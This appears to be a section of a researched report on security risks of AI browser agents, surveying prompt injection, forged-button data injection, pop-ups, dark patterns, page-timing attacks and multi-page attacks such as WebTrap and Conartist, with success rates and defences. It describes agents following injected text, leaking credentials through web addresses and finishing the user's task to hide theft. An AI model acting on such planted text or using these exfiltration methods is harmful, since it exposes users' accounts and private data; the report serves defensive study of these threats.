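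The attack on Claude in Chrome began when a user asked for a summary of recent emails, which a read-only system could also have provided. One of the emails contained hidden instructions. The attacker obtained the contents of the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. The agent could also watch the inbox for verification codes and pass them on, which allowed the attacker to take over the user's Slack and X accounts. Someone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords of accounts linked to it, so the harm can spread from one signed-in site to many others.

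Zenity published the details in August 2026. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged the report on Atlas, and Anthropic had classified the one on Claude as "informative". Neither company had fixed the problem, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI withdrew Atlas a few days later. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, records that the researchers also reported weaknesses in browsers from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. The demonstrations show that full attacks were possible on the versions Zenity tested, but they give no success rate.

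### Four zones and the paths between them

Trail of Bits offers a way to work out in advance what an injection could do to a given product. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones, areas that ought to exchange data only under control:

- the chat, including the agent's record of the conversation
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data
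- the rest of the internet, including the attacker's sites.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits identifies four ways this can go wrong. "Injection" brings untrusted text into the chat. "Context in" brings in private data from the user's websites. "Context out" sends data from the chat to the wider internet. "Reverse context in" lets data from the chat change something on the user's websites or in the browser, such as which account is signed in.

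The harm a hostile page can do depends on what the system reading it can do. If the page can only inject instructions, the result is a false answer. If the system can also send data out, an attacker can steal the conversation, which may not contain much of interest. If it can also bring in data from other sites, the attacker can steal data from any site where the user is signed in. In one test, a page that the user had asked the agent to summarize contained instructions to open another site, find the signed-in user's name there, and send it out as part of a web address.

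Injected instructions can also make an agent carry data from its chat into a website, which Trail of Bits calls "reverse context in." The firm wrote a page that used this method to make the agent sign the user in to the attacker's account. The user could then have typed private information into that account, thinking it was their own.

EchoLeak fits this scheme too. The email was the injection, Copilot's search of internal documents brought private data into the chat, and the image carried that data out. A system that only reads can therefore suffer three of the four violations if its makers connect it to private data and leave a way for that data to get out. The fourth requires a system that can change something, so it most clearly separates systems that act from those that only read.

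Limiting an agent to approved sites, as some browsers do, does not always stop it from leaking data. The researchers got data out by having the agent include it in a Google search alongside rare words. The site owner could then find the search in Google's statistics on the terms that lead people to a page.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products in these tests because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Perplexity separately hired Trail of Bits to audit Comet before launch, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

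### Nine outcomes and what each requires

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists nine things an attacker could achieve by posting a comment or placing an advertisement where an agent would read it, along with what each requires beyond a misled agent. Its tests covered only agents, so the last column below is an inference from what a reading-only system can do.

| Outcome | What it requires | Can it happen to a reading-only system? |
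|---|---|---|
| False or misleading answer | Nothing more | Yes |
| Task abandoned | Nothing more | Yes, but the user only lacks an answer |
| Endless loop of actions | Nothing more | No |
| Visit to a site the attacker chose | Nothing more | No, though it may recommend the site |
| Theft of private information | Logins or stored credentials | Only if it has private data and a way out |
| Actions in the user's name | Logins or stored credentials | No |
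| Theft of login details | Saved passwords, or a login that allows a password reset | No |
| Theft of files from the computer | Access to files | Only if it has the files and a way out |
| Camera or microphone switched on | Permission the user gave a site earlier | No |

Four outcomes require no login or special permission, so every agent is exposed to them. The other five depend on how the agent runs. An agent in a remote browser that keeps no logins is exposed to only those four. An agent that runs remotely but remembers logins is exposed to seven. One that runs in a fresh browser on the user's own computer is exposed to eight, because it may also reach files. An extension in the user's everyday browser is exposed to all nine. A system that only reads and has no private data is exposed to two.

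These counts don't measure harm, since an abandoned task and a stolen password each count once, but they do suggest that the ability to act matters less than the access that comes with it. When a system that only reads is also allowed to browse, a hostile page can trap it in an endless loop or send it to an unwanted site, which are mostly nuisances. Everything in the lower half of the table becomes possible once the agent also has the user's logins, files and permissions.

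In the tests, an extension called Do Browser joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on because a comment said a better summary was available there. It also posted a confession of theft to a test account on Twitter. Browser Use, which opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, sent a system file to the attacker. OpenAI's Operator, an earlier remote agent that worked from screenshots, was harder to misuse. It usually asked before submitting anything, and posted an unwanted comment only when the user had said they would be away and asked it to handle the whole task.

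In tests of Browser Use with several models, each combination of attack and model succeeded in 80% to 100% of 20 trials. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers sometimes reworded the harder attacks until they worked. The requirements in the table are less likely to become outdated, because they depend on what the agent can access and not on the model. For example, a comment can't make an agent post from an account the agent can't reach, even if the comment easily misleads it.

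## How can a page misdirect a click?

A page can misdirect a click even when the agent is still doing what its user asked. The agent clicks what looks like the right button, but the click buys something, downloads a file or opens the attacker's site. This differs from obeying an injected instruction, where the agent drops the user's task for the attacker's.

### A review that imitates a button

An agent that works from a page summary clicks by number, and a program matches the number to a button using a list that the model never receives. This is safe only as long as the model connects each number with the right button. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, broke that connection with a product review. Their attack works like this:

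1. The attacker learns how the agent formats its page summaries, for example by running it on their own computer. Many agents number elements in the order they appear, so the attacker can work out which number the shop's "Buy Now" button will get. Suppose it is 3.
2. The attacker posts a review that includes a line in the format of a summary entry. The line describes a "Read More" button and gives it the number 3.
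3. A user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, and the program copies the attacker's review into the page summary as ordinary text.
4. The model treats the line as a real button and outputs an instruction to click element 3, in order to read the rest of the review.
5. The program looks up element 3, which is "Buy Now", and clicks it.

On Claude in Chrome, a request to summarize reviews ended in a one-click order for a product the user never asked for. The review used in the attack didn't ask the model to buy anything, and the model was still working on the user's summary when it clicked. The shop's page and the program's list also stayed intact. A misdirected click does the most harm on pages like this one, where a single click can commit the user to something. *Agent Data Injection*, Choi's short post about the attack, adds that it still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

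The attack also worked on Nanobrowser, an open-source web agent, and on Antigravity, a Google coding tool that can browse. Antigravity's summaries gave each element's screen position as well as its number, and the researchers could forge both. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it labelled elements with random characters generated at run time, which the attacker couldn't predict.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation before it clicked, but this didn't help because it said only that it wanted to click on the website, not which button or why. A user who had asked for a summary of several reviews would have expected some clicking and had no way to tell this click from a legitimate one.

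Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports. Nanobrowser's makers had not replied when the paper came out.

Choi and colleagues tested how easily six models make this mistake by giving them artificial page summaries with forged buttons and asking questions such as which number belonged to the "Submit" button. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro returned the attacker's number in 33.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, Gemini 3 Flash in 93.3%, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini in 100%. The models only answered questions, so these rates don't measure how often a complete agent would press the wrong button.

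A forged button can work even with the wrong punctuation. GPT-5.2 accepted between 20% and 53.3% of forged buttons when the researchers used the wrong brackets or other marks, whereas SQL injection requires the precise punctuation that the database recognizes. This makes the attack hard to filter out. When the researchers stripped all such characters from the untrusted text, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 26.7%, but the models' accuracy on harmless pages also fell, from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%, because ordinary text needs punctuation too.

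### Mistaking data for trusted data

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection, and they describe how it differs from the more familiar kind of prompt injection in two formulas. Let I be the instructions from the developer and user, T the trusted data (such as element numbers), U the untrusted data (such as reviews), and A the text that the attacker adds to it. In simplified notation, a successful instruction injection has this effect:

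LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

The model produces nearly the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions. A successful data injection has a different effect:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Here the output is nearly the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the trusted data. The left sides are identical because in both cases the attacker writes something where the agent will read it. But a protection that only stops data from being treated as instructions doesn't prevent the second case.

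The researchers tested this with GPT-5.2 on 96 simulated tasks involving email, Slack, cloud storage, banking and travel. They used 935 instruction injections from an existing benchmark and 108 data injections of their own. With or without added protections, at most 0.7% of the instruction injections succeeded. Data injections did far better:

| Protection | How it works | Successful data injections |
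|---|---|---|
| None added | Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes the data's format hard to forge | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has a separate model read the untrusted data | 25.0% |
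| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Blocks actions that break set rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tracks indirect influences as well | 0% |

Prompt Guard caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the data injections, which contain no commands for it to find. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 data injections to a human but gave the right reason for only one. Clicking "Read More" fits a request to summarize reviews, so AlignmentCheck has little evidence of an attack. The program that now checks each action in Claude in Chrome may face the same difficulty, though the study didn't test it. The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent.

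None of these tasks involved clicking on web pages, so the 50% does not measure how often clicks are captured. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because developers have had time to train their models against the kind of instruction injection found in public benchmarks, while the data injections were new. Similar training against data injections might narrow the gap.

A system that only reads can make the same mistake, but it has no click to lose. Choi and colleagues sent ChatGPT and Claude an email whose body imitated a second email from someone else. Asked who had sent the message, the assistants named the wrong person. That could matter a great deal if the message asks for a payment, but the user still has to make the payment. (A coding agent that is wrong about who wrote a comment may run the attacker's command itself.)

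### Pop-ups

An attacker can misdirect an agent that works from screenshots by adding something to the picture that attracts the click, even though there is no numbered list to forge. In the best-known test, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) drew pop-ups onto the screens of agents running on five models from 2024. Each pop-up had a headline that summarized the user's request, an instruction to click at given coordinates, and an "OK" button. Most people would have recognized it as junk and ignored it.

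The agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. This per-step rate probably overstates the share of tasks an attacker could hijack. Clicking a pop-up had no effect in the tests, so a stuck agent could click one after another and add to the count each time. The attacker also knew what the user had asked for, which a real advertiser wouldn't. When the researchers had a model guess the request from the screen instead, the attack's success rate fell by 61% in relative terms.

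Simple protections did little to stop the attacks. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" still left attack success rates between 56.7% and 77.9%, and telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

Newer models resist standard pop-ups better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 strongly resisted pop-ups and banners, while GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 tests, often clicked them. But GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice when a shop sent it to a different domain or changed a price, and continued to checkout.

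Attackers have improved too. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) generates pop-ups during the task, using the agent's last three screenshots to fit them to what the agent is doing. The operator of an ordinary website can't see those screenshots but does know which of the site's pages the agent has visited. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) tested attackers who revise their pop-ups to get past defences. Averaged over the defences tested, every combination of pop-up design and goal succeeded at least 78% of the time. Even without revision, pop-ups that aimed to start a download succeeded in 92.1% of cases against a browser agent and 82% against a computer-use agent. Downloads were the easiest goal because they needed only the first click, whereas stealing a login required the agent to continue on another page.

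A pop-up can also misdirect an agent without containing any instructions. Websites in Europe often show a cookie notice that visitors must dismiss, so an agent may routinely look for one before doing anything else. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) exploits this routine by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The agent's program used a vision model to locate the cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake, and the click took the agent to the attacker's page. The agent's protections against prompt injection didn't help because dismissing cookie notices was part of its own plan. An attacker could buy the ad space, since a standard banner lets the advertiser choose both the picture and the link.

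A system that only reads might repeat a pop-up's claims in its answer, but it can't start the download or follow the link.

### Decoys and altered images

An element that misdirects a click can be harmless in itself. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed ordinary icons from real software on screenshots to draw clicks away from the right target. The icons could not cover the target or look too much like it. A model proposed several icons and positions, and the researchers tested where the agent would click, then started the next round from the most promising arrangement.

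Across 19 models, this search worked much better than placing icons at random, by a factor of 3.5 to 6.9 on the most resistant models. Once an arrangement had succeeded, the models clicked one of the added icons in over 15% of further trials, compared with under 1% for random icons. Such a picture contains nothing objectionable for a filter to detect. But the researchers edited the screenshots directly and knew the agent's next step and the correct button's position, both of which an attacker on the live web would have to guess.

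An attacker can also alter a picture so that it misleads the model without showing a readable message. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) adjusted a normal 700 by 500 pixel image until the model responded with the attacker's text, changing each pixel by at most about 32 of 256 brightness levels. They then put the image on a web page and had agents visit the page during harmless tasks. They wanted to make the agents run commands, but the results also show where any attack through an image can fail.

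Across 600 cases, the models produced the attacker's text in 84.5%. The surrounding program recognized it as a valid action in 47%, and the attack had its intended effect on the computer in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the text every time, but the attack never had any effect. With Qwen3.5-4B, the attack succeeded in 55.8% of cases. A study that measured only the models' output would have rated UI-TARS as the more vulnerable of the two.

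These attacks are fragile. In a separate test, the image worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position on the page, but in none of 96 attempts after the researchers moved it. All five models had only four to nine billion parameters, and the researchers optimized each image using the inner workings of the model they were attacking. The method therefore doesn't transfer directly to commercial models such as Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret.

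The first of the three stages could work on a system that only reads, if that system receives screenshots. The system would then output strange text instead of a summary, but nothing would execute that text.

### Designs that manipulate people too

The pages described so far involve an attacker, but an ordinary shop can also get clicks its customers didn't intend. Dark patterns are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into doing what benefits the designer, such as a checkout page with an expensive delivery option already selected. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that both site owners and advertisers use them to make money or collect personal data. Dark patterns were common long before AI agents, and they break no browser rule because a site may arrange its own pages however it likes.

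*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested how well dark patterns work on agents. It used 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Every dark pattern was avoidable, and the user's task could always be completed. For comparison, 200 people did the same kinds of tasks without knowing what the study was about.

On the artificial sites, the dark patterns succeeded against the six agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, and against people in 31%. The real sites gave similar results, with 55% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial sites, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks themselves were not too hard for them. The gap between agents and people depended on the type of design:

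| Type | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A paid extra already in the basket | 50–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | A countdown to the end of an offer | 50–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | A confusing double negative about sharing data | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others are viewing the item | 60–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 85.7–100% | 44% |
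| Forced action | An unnecessary demand to create an account | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

People did worst on sneaking, where one of the agents slightly outperformed them. The gap between people and agents was largest on social proof. Most people have learned to discount a claim that dozens of others are looking at the same kettle, but the agents often treated it as evidence.

More reasoning sometimes made this worse. In one task, a user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up said one air fryer would soon be gone forever. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different product. With a larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated it as a possible sign that the advertised air fryer was worthwhile, and bought it.

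Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible to dark patterns. When they increased Gemini's reasoning allowance from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, though OpenAI's o3 showed no increase with more reasoning. Among four sizes of the Qwen-2.5-VL model, the rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in about half of its runs it neither finished the task nor triggered the dark pattern. Some of its apparent resistance may be a failure to get far enough to encounter the dark pattern.

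The study also tested two protections. Explaining dark patterns to the agent in advance reduced their success by 12% on average, and having a second model point them out reduced it by 28.6%. The same button can be legitimate on one page and a trap on another, so the agent has to work out which it is before clicking. *Don't Click That* (2026), which tries to teach agents to avoid such traps, counts a "Continue" button as correct if it advances the user's task and as a trap if it leads to extra purchases or data collection.

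Only some of these designs can affect a system that just reads. False urgency or popularity can bias its recommendation, but it has no basket for a shop to sneak items into and no account to cancel. Its user must then go through the checkout themselves, where they meet the same dark patterns. An agent's 60% to 79% should therefore be compared with the 31% for people rather than with zero.

### Pages that change before the click

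A click can also go wrong when the model has read the page correctly, because the page may change before the agent clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. The agent looks at the page and picks a spot to click, but an advertisement loads there while the model is still working, so the click opens the advertisement. A person would usually see the advertisement appear and wait.

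Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks and s₂ its state when the agent acts. An action a goes wrong if it refers to something different in the two states:

Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The difference can be in what the agent clicks, as at Forbes, or in what the click commits the user to. Suppose the agent finds a kettle at $38, within the user's limit of $40, but the price rises to $45 before it clicks "Buy". The agent presses the button it chose but exceeds the user's limit.

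A shop already controls what its own buttons do, so it gains little by moving them. The timing of a move matters more to an advertiser whose content appears on a legitimate page, or to a seller who wants to get past a limit the user set.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Seven clicked the wrong thing when the layout changed. The other three select an element by its identity instead of its position, so their click either reached the right element or failed. Numbering the elements protects against a button that moves, but a forged review exploits those same numbers. All ten agents failed when a price or other value changed, and when a login code or similar item expired before they could submit it.

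The gap between an agent's screenshot and its action is long enough for an attacker to use. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. Xu then made a hidden window appear where Claude was going to click, one second after the screenshot. The window received the click in all 45 trials. It also received 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks but none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because those models aimed slightly lower, which an attacker could allow for. However, this attacker was already running a program on the user's computer, and someone in that position usually has easier ways to do harm.

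Misdirecting a click is simpler on a phone, because anyone who knows the number can make a notification appear. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent text messages to Android agents while they worked. They call this "active" because the attacker intervenes during the task instead of waiting for the agent to reach a particular page. A notification took only 1.2 seconds to appear over the app, so it could arrive while a model was still producing its response, which took about 3 to 12 seconds.

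Timing alone disrupted 5% to 26% of tasks in the main test. When the researchers also sent messages claiming that the task was finished, the rate reached 93% for one combination of agent and model. That model completed only 13% of its tasks without an attack, so the figure is weak evidence about better models. The highest rate with GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was 72%.

Checking the page again just before acting is a fairly good remedy for this problem. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to one agent that recorded changes to the page while the model was working and cancelled the action if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, even with a written warning to be careful about page changes, and in none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn and shortened the attacker's opportunity from several seconds to about 0.13 seconds.

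The monitor also stops the agent when a page changes for innocent reasons, such as a new advertisement, which could become annoying on busy sites. Which attacks it catches depends on what it checks. Xu's version mainly compared screenshots. It stopped every attack that used a visible window but missed nearly all that covered the page with a transparent layer, because the layer left the two screenshots identical.

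A system that only reads can also be a few seconds out of date. It might report that a kettle costs $38 when the price has just risen to $45, but the user will see the new price before paying.

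## What does moving from page to page add to the risk?

An attacker can trick an agent on a single page with a forged button or a fake cookie notice, but has more to exploit when the agent moves between pages. The agent reads more text by strangers, and it reads this text over several turns, so an attacker can build up a false story one piece at a time. Links and redirects influence where the agent goes next. Opening a page also sends its address to a website, so the agent can leak private data in the address without ever filling in a form.

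### The chance of meeting an attack

Suppose, for illustration, that one web page in 1,000 contains an injection, far more than the 8 in a million that Khodayari and colleagues found. If each page is an independent draw, we can calculate the chance of meeting at least one injection with the formula for repeated attack attempts, replacing the success rate with the share of hostile pages. A system that summarizes one page has a 0.1% chance of meeting an injection. The chance is 2% for an agent that opens twenty pages to buy a kettle, and 9.5% for one that opens a hundred.

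Treating each page as an independent risk is a poor assumption, though, because injections cluster on particular sites. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 affected pages in Common Crawl on only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. Across all their sources, one template asking for a story about a given topic appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

To see what clustering does, suppose that one site in 100 has injections, on a tenth of its pages. The overall share of hostile pages is still one in 1,000, but the chance of meeting one now depends on how the agent moves around:

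| Pages opened | Each on a different site | All on one randomly chosen site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

On a single site, an agent's chance of encountering an injection never exceeds 1%, however many pages it opens, because 99 sites in 100 are clean. But an agent that lands on an affected site encounters an average of two injections in twenty pages, which gives the attacker more than one opportunity to influence it.

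An attacker who chooses where to put the text can also do much better than either column shows. On the artificial website in *WebTrap*, three of the 1,022 ordinary pages, not counting the starting page, came up in every normal run. When an agent follows a hostile link, it goes to a page the attacker chose.

### An attack in three stages

*WebTrap*, from May 2026, shows how an attack can span several pages. Some of an attacker's goals, such as creating an access key and sending it to someone, take many steps, and a single injected instruction has to keep influencing the agent throughout. In more than half of the runs in a pilot study, agents followed an instruction to visit one extra page and come back. They were less likely to follow a detour through several pages, and only 40% did so on the more complex site.

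The researchers therefore split the attack into three texts, each of which only has to get the agent to the next. In one example, a user asks the agent to search a travel website for a page about separate cooking utensils for guests with allergies. The attacker wants a key to the user's account on GitLab, a service where programmers store code.

1. The first text, on the home page, claims that the page is out of date and gives a different route through the hotel pages. It doesn't mention the attacker's goal, so the agent has little reason to refuse.
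2. The second text, further along that route, presents creating the key as a safety requirement that comes before the user's task. It directs the agent to a page about allergens.
3. The allergens page has a link to GitLab. The third text instructs the agent to follow the link, create the key, open an outside web address that includes the key, and then return to finish the user's task.

The attacker writes all three texts in advance, without knowing the user's exact question or which model the agent runs on, and can't watch the agent work. Only the first text needs to be on a page the agent would normally visit.

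The last instruction, to finish the user's task, is meant to hide the theft. *WebTrap* assumes that users don't watch each step and see only whether the agent completed the task. They might become suspicious if the agent abandoned it, but a correct answer gives them no sign that anything happened. The paper therefore measures how often the agent both achieves the attacker's goal and completes the user's task in the same run.

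On the longest tasks, which were ten pages deep, *WebTrap*'s attack achieved the attacker's goal in 66.7% of 24 GitLab cases and 77.8% of 18 cases involving Reddit, using the DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus model. The best of six older attacks succeeded in 58.3% of the GitLab cases, only two cases fewer. The gap was much larger for concealed attacks, in which the user's task also succeeded. This happened in 47.6% of *WebTrap*'s 126 runs on long tasks, compared with 17.5% for the best of the older attacks.

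All three stages contributed to this. Removing any one of them reduced the success rate on the GitLab cases to between 12.5% and 37.5%, and the third text alone succeeded in 25% of them.

These rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect on the real web. The researchers put the first text on the page visited most often during tasks, reduced the attacker's goals to a series of clicks, and built a travel site with a convenient link to GitLab. The attack succeeded less often against three other models, at 37.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. All three are small, cheap models, and the study didn't test the strongest ones.

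### An attacker that adapts its story

The texts in *WebTrap* stay the same throughout a run. In *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, November 2026), an automated attacker writes each step after seeing how the agent responded to the last one.

The attacker first runs ordinary tasks to find out which files, emails or pages the agent often reads and an outsider could edit. It then plants a false but plausible claim that connects the user's task to the attacker's goal. The next step relies on that claim, so the harmful action looks like part of the job. If the agent refuses, the attacker records the reason and changes the claim or plants it somewhere else.

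In one web browsing test, the attacker tried to get the agent to download security documentation from a malicious link. The agent found too little evidence that the link was genuine. The attacker then added a forged post calling the link an official copy of the documentation, and the agent visited the link. A warning about unfamiliar links might not have helped, because the agent looked for evidence and the attacker had supplied it.

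Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with email, databases, files and websites. Across 576 cases, with up to three attempts at each, the attacker's success depended heavily on the model and the setting:

| Model | Single-step attack, all cases | Conartist, all cases | Conartist, web browsing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
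| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 17.2% | 3.6% |

The single-step attack only stated the attacker's goal as an instruction, so its failure shows that these models resist blunt requests, not that every single-step attack would fail. MUZZLE, an older automated attack that also uses its failed attempts to improve, is a tougher comparison. It succeeded in 5.6% to 17.7% of cases.

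Rong and colleagues also ran 24 test cases involving Reddit on agents that operate a computer through the screen. Conartist succeeded in 66.7% of these cases with Qwen3.5-Plus, compared with 37.5% for MUZZLE.

The web browsing column is the most relevant to navigation, and its rates are low, especially for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The attacker could also follow the agent's run in detail and plant new text while the agent was working, which a stranger on the web could not do. When the researchers removed this advantage and reused earlier strategies, the attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on tasks whose goals had changed and 2.8% of the time with randomly assigned tasks. Those rates are closer to what someone could achieve by planting text on a public page and waiting. But each OpenClaw case cost the attacker only about 10 cents, so even a 3% success rate could be worthwhile.

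### A game that ends in theft

In June 2026, the security vendor LayerX described a simpler way to give an agent a false context. It created a web page with a puzzle based on the video game BioShock and asked AI browsers to play. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent had learned this rule, the game's next step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected the agent to the user's work account on GitHub, where it copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker as part of the game.

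The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, while Anthropic attempted a fix that didn't work. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that Perplexity closed the report without acting and the other three companies never responded.

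LayerX says the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they treated their situation as fictional. This is plausible, but LayerX describes no test of the same redirect without the game. The agents might have copied the text anyway because it looked like the next step in their user's task. The demonstration, which used credentials in a harmless test file, shows that the attack was possible on six products. LayerX gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

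Whatever the explanation, the redirect allowed theft across origins. The agent opened an address on the game's own site and was redirected to a different site where the user was signed in. A safety check that looked only at the address the agent had chosen would have missed the redirect.

### Data hidden in a web address

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both extracted private data by adding it to a web address. An agent can leak data the same way whenever it opens a page, because websites often record the addresses visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that even previewing a link can send such a request in the background, so the user may never notice.

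*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small model would leak data in this way. A user asked the agent to summarize a page, and the attacker's instruction was in text such as the page's title or description. The agent sent private data to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks that examined only the final answer missed 95% of these leaks, because the answer could still be a harmless summary. The researchers also had the agent split a secret across several requests, so that each one revealed less and could get past simple filters.

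The 89% figure is weak evidence about current commercial agents, because the model, Qwen2.5 7B, was small and the researchers had placed the secret directly in its context. More generally, an agent that returns a correct summary may also have taken other actions.

Trail of Bits used a Google search to get around a restriction to approved sites. OpenAI notes that such restrictions can also fail because many legitimate sites have redirects that can send a visitor to the attacker. Its own defence checks the exact address. ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses already found by an OpenAI crawler, which records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations, so an address containing one user's private data is unlikely to be among them. If the crawler hasn't found an address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI has used the same mechanism for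 navigation in Atlas and Deep Research.

An attacker can still get around this check by using several ordinary addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes a method that OpenAI also acknowledges. The attacker creates a public page for each letter and digit and waits for the crawler to index them, then injects instructions for the agent to spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. The sequence of visits reveals the secret even though no address contains private data.

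If the attacker has m such pages, each visit can convey up to log₂(m) bits. With 36 pages, each visit can convey one letter or digit. With 1,000 pages, it could convey three digits, so the agent could leak a six-digit login code in two visits.

The method is awkward because requests can arrive out of order and a browser may reuse a stored copy of a page instead of requesting it again. Embrace The Red suggests making it harder by preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in one session. The blog still calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement, because an attacker can no longer just append a whole document to an address.

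### Does a longer task help the agent notice?

More steps should also give an agent more chances to spot an attack. If an attack needs k separate texts, and the agent has an independent chance q of catching each one, all of them get through with probability

(1-q)^k

If q is 30%, a single text gets through 70% of the time, but a sequence of three gets through only 34% of the time. By this reasoning, splitting an attack into stages should weaken it.

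In *WebTrap*, moving from page to page made the attack stronger. One reason is that q depends on what the text says. A text that only recommends a different route is harder to recognize as an attack than one that asks for an access key. The chances also depend on each other, since an agent that has accepted the first text may find the second more believable.

Longer tasks also seemed to help the attacker. *WebTrap* succeeded in 54.8% of cases on tasks six pages deep and 71.4% on tasks ten pages deep. This difference of seven cases out of 42 is only suggestive. The attack used three hostile texts at every length, so the longer tasks added harmless pages without giving the agent more of those texts to notice.

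The researchers then gave the agent records of routes through folders, some correct and some wrong, and asked whether each was right. As the routes grew from four steps to ten, the share that the agent judged wrong rose from 52.6% to 82.5%. The increase applied to correct and incorrect routes alike, so the agent got no better at telling them apart. It also became more likely to continue along whichever route it was on.

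Noticing something suspicious may not be enough to stop an attack. Of Conartist's 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus, 144 got past the agent's own safety checks. Sometimes checking caused the harm, as when an agent opened a link in a forged email to find out whether the email was genuine. In another case, a fake review of the British Museum asked for the user's full card number, supposedly to confirm a hotel booking. The agent eventually refused, but only after opening the user's private profile.

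Still, the extra chances to notice an attack do stop some of them. In about 63% of MUZZLE's failed attacks, the agent checked or questioned what it had read. In the Reddit tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had a separate filter that checked new screenshots for prompt injections as the agent worked. Conartist succeeded in 16.7% of those cases, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, but Claude completed only 41.7% of its users' tasks.

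## What follows when the agent can also run commands and handle files?

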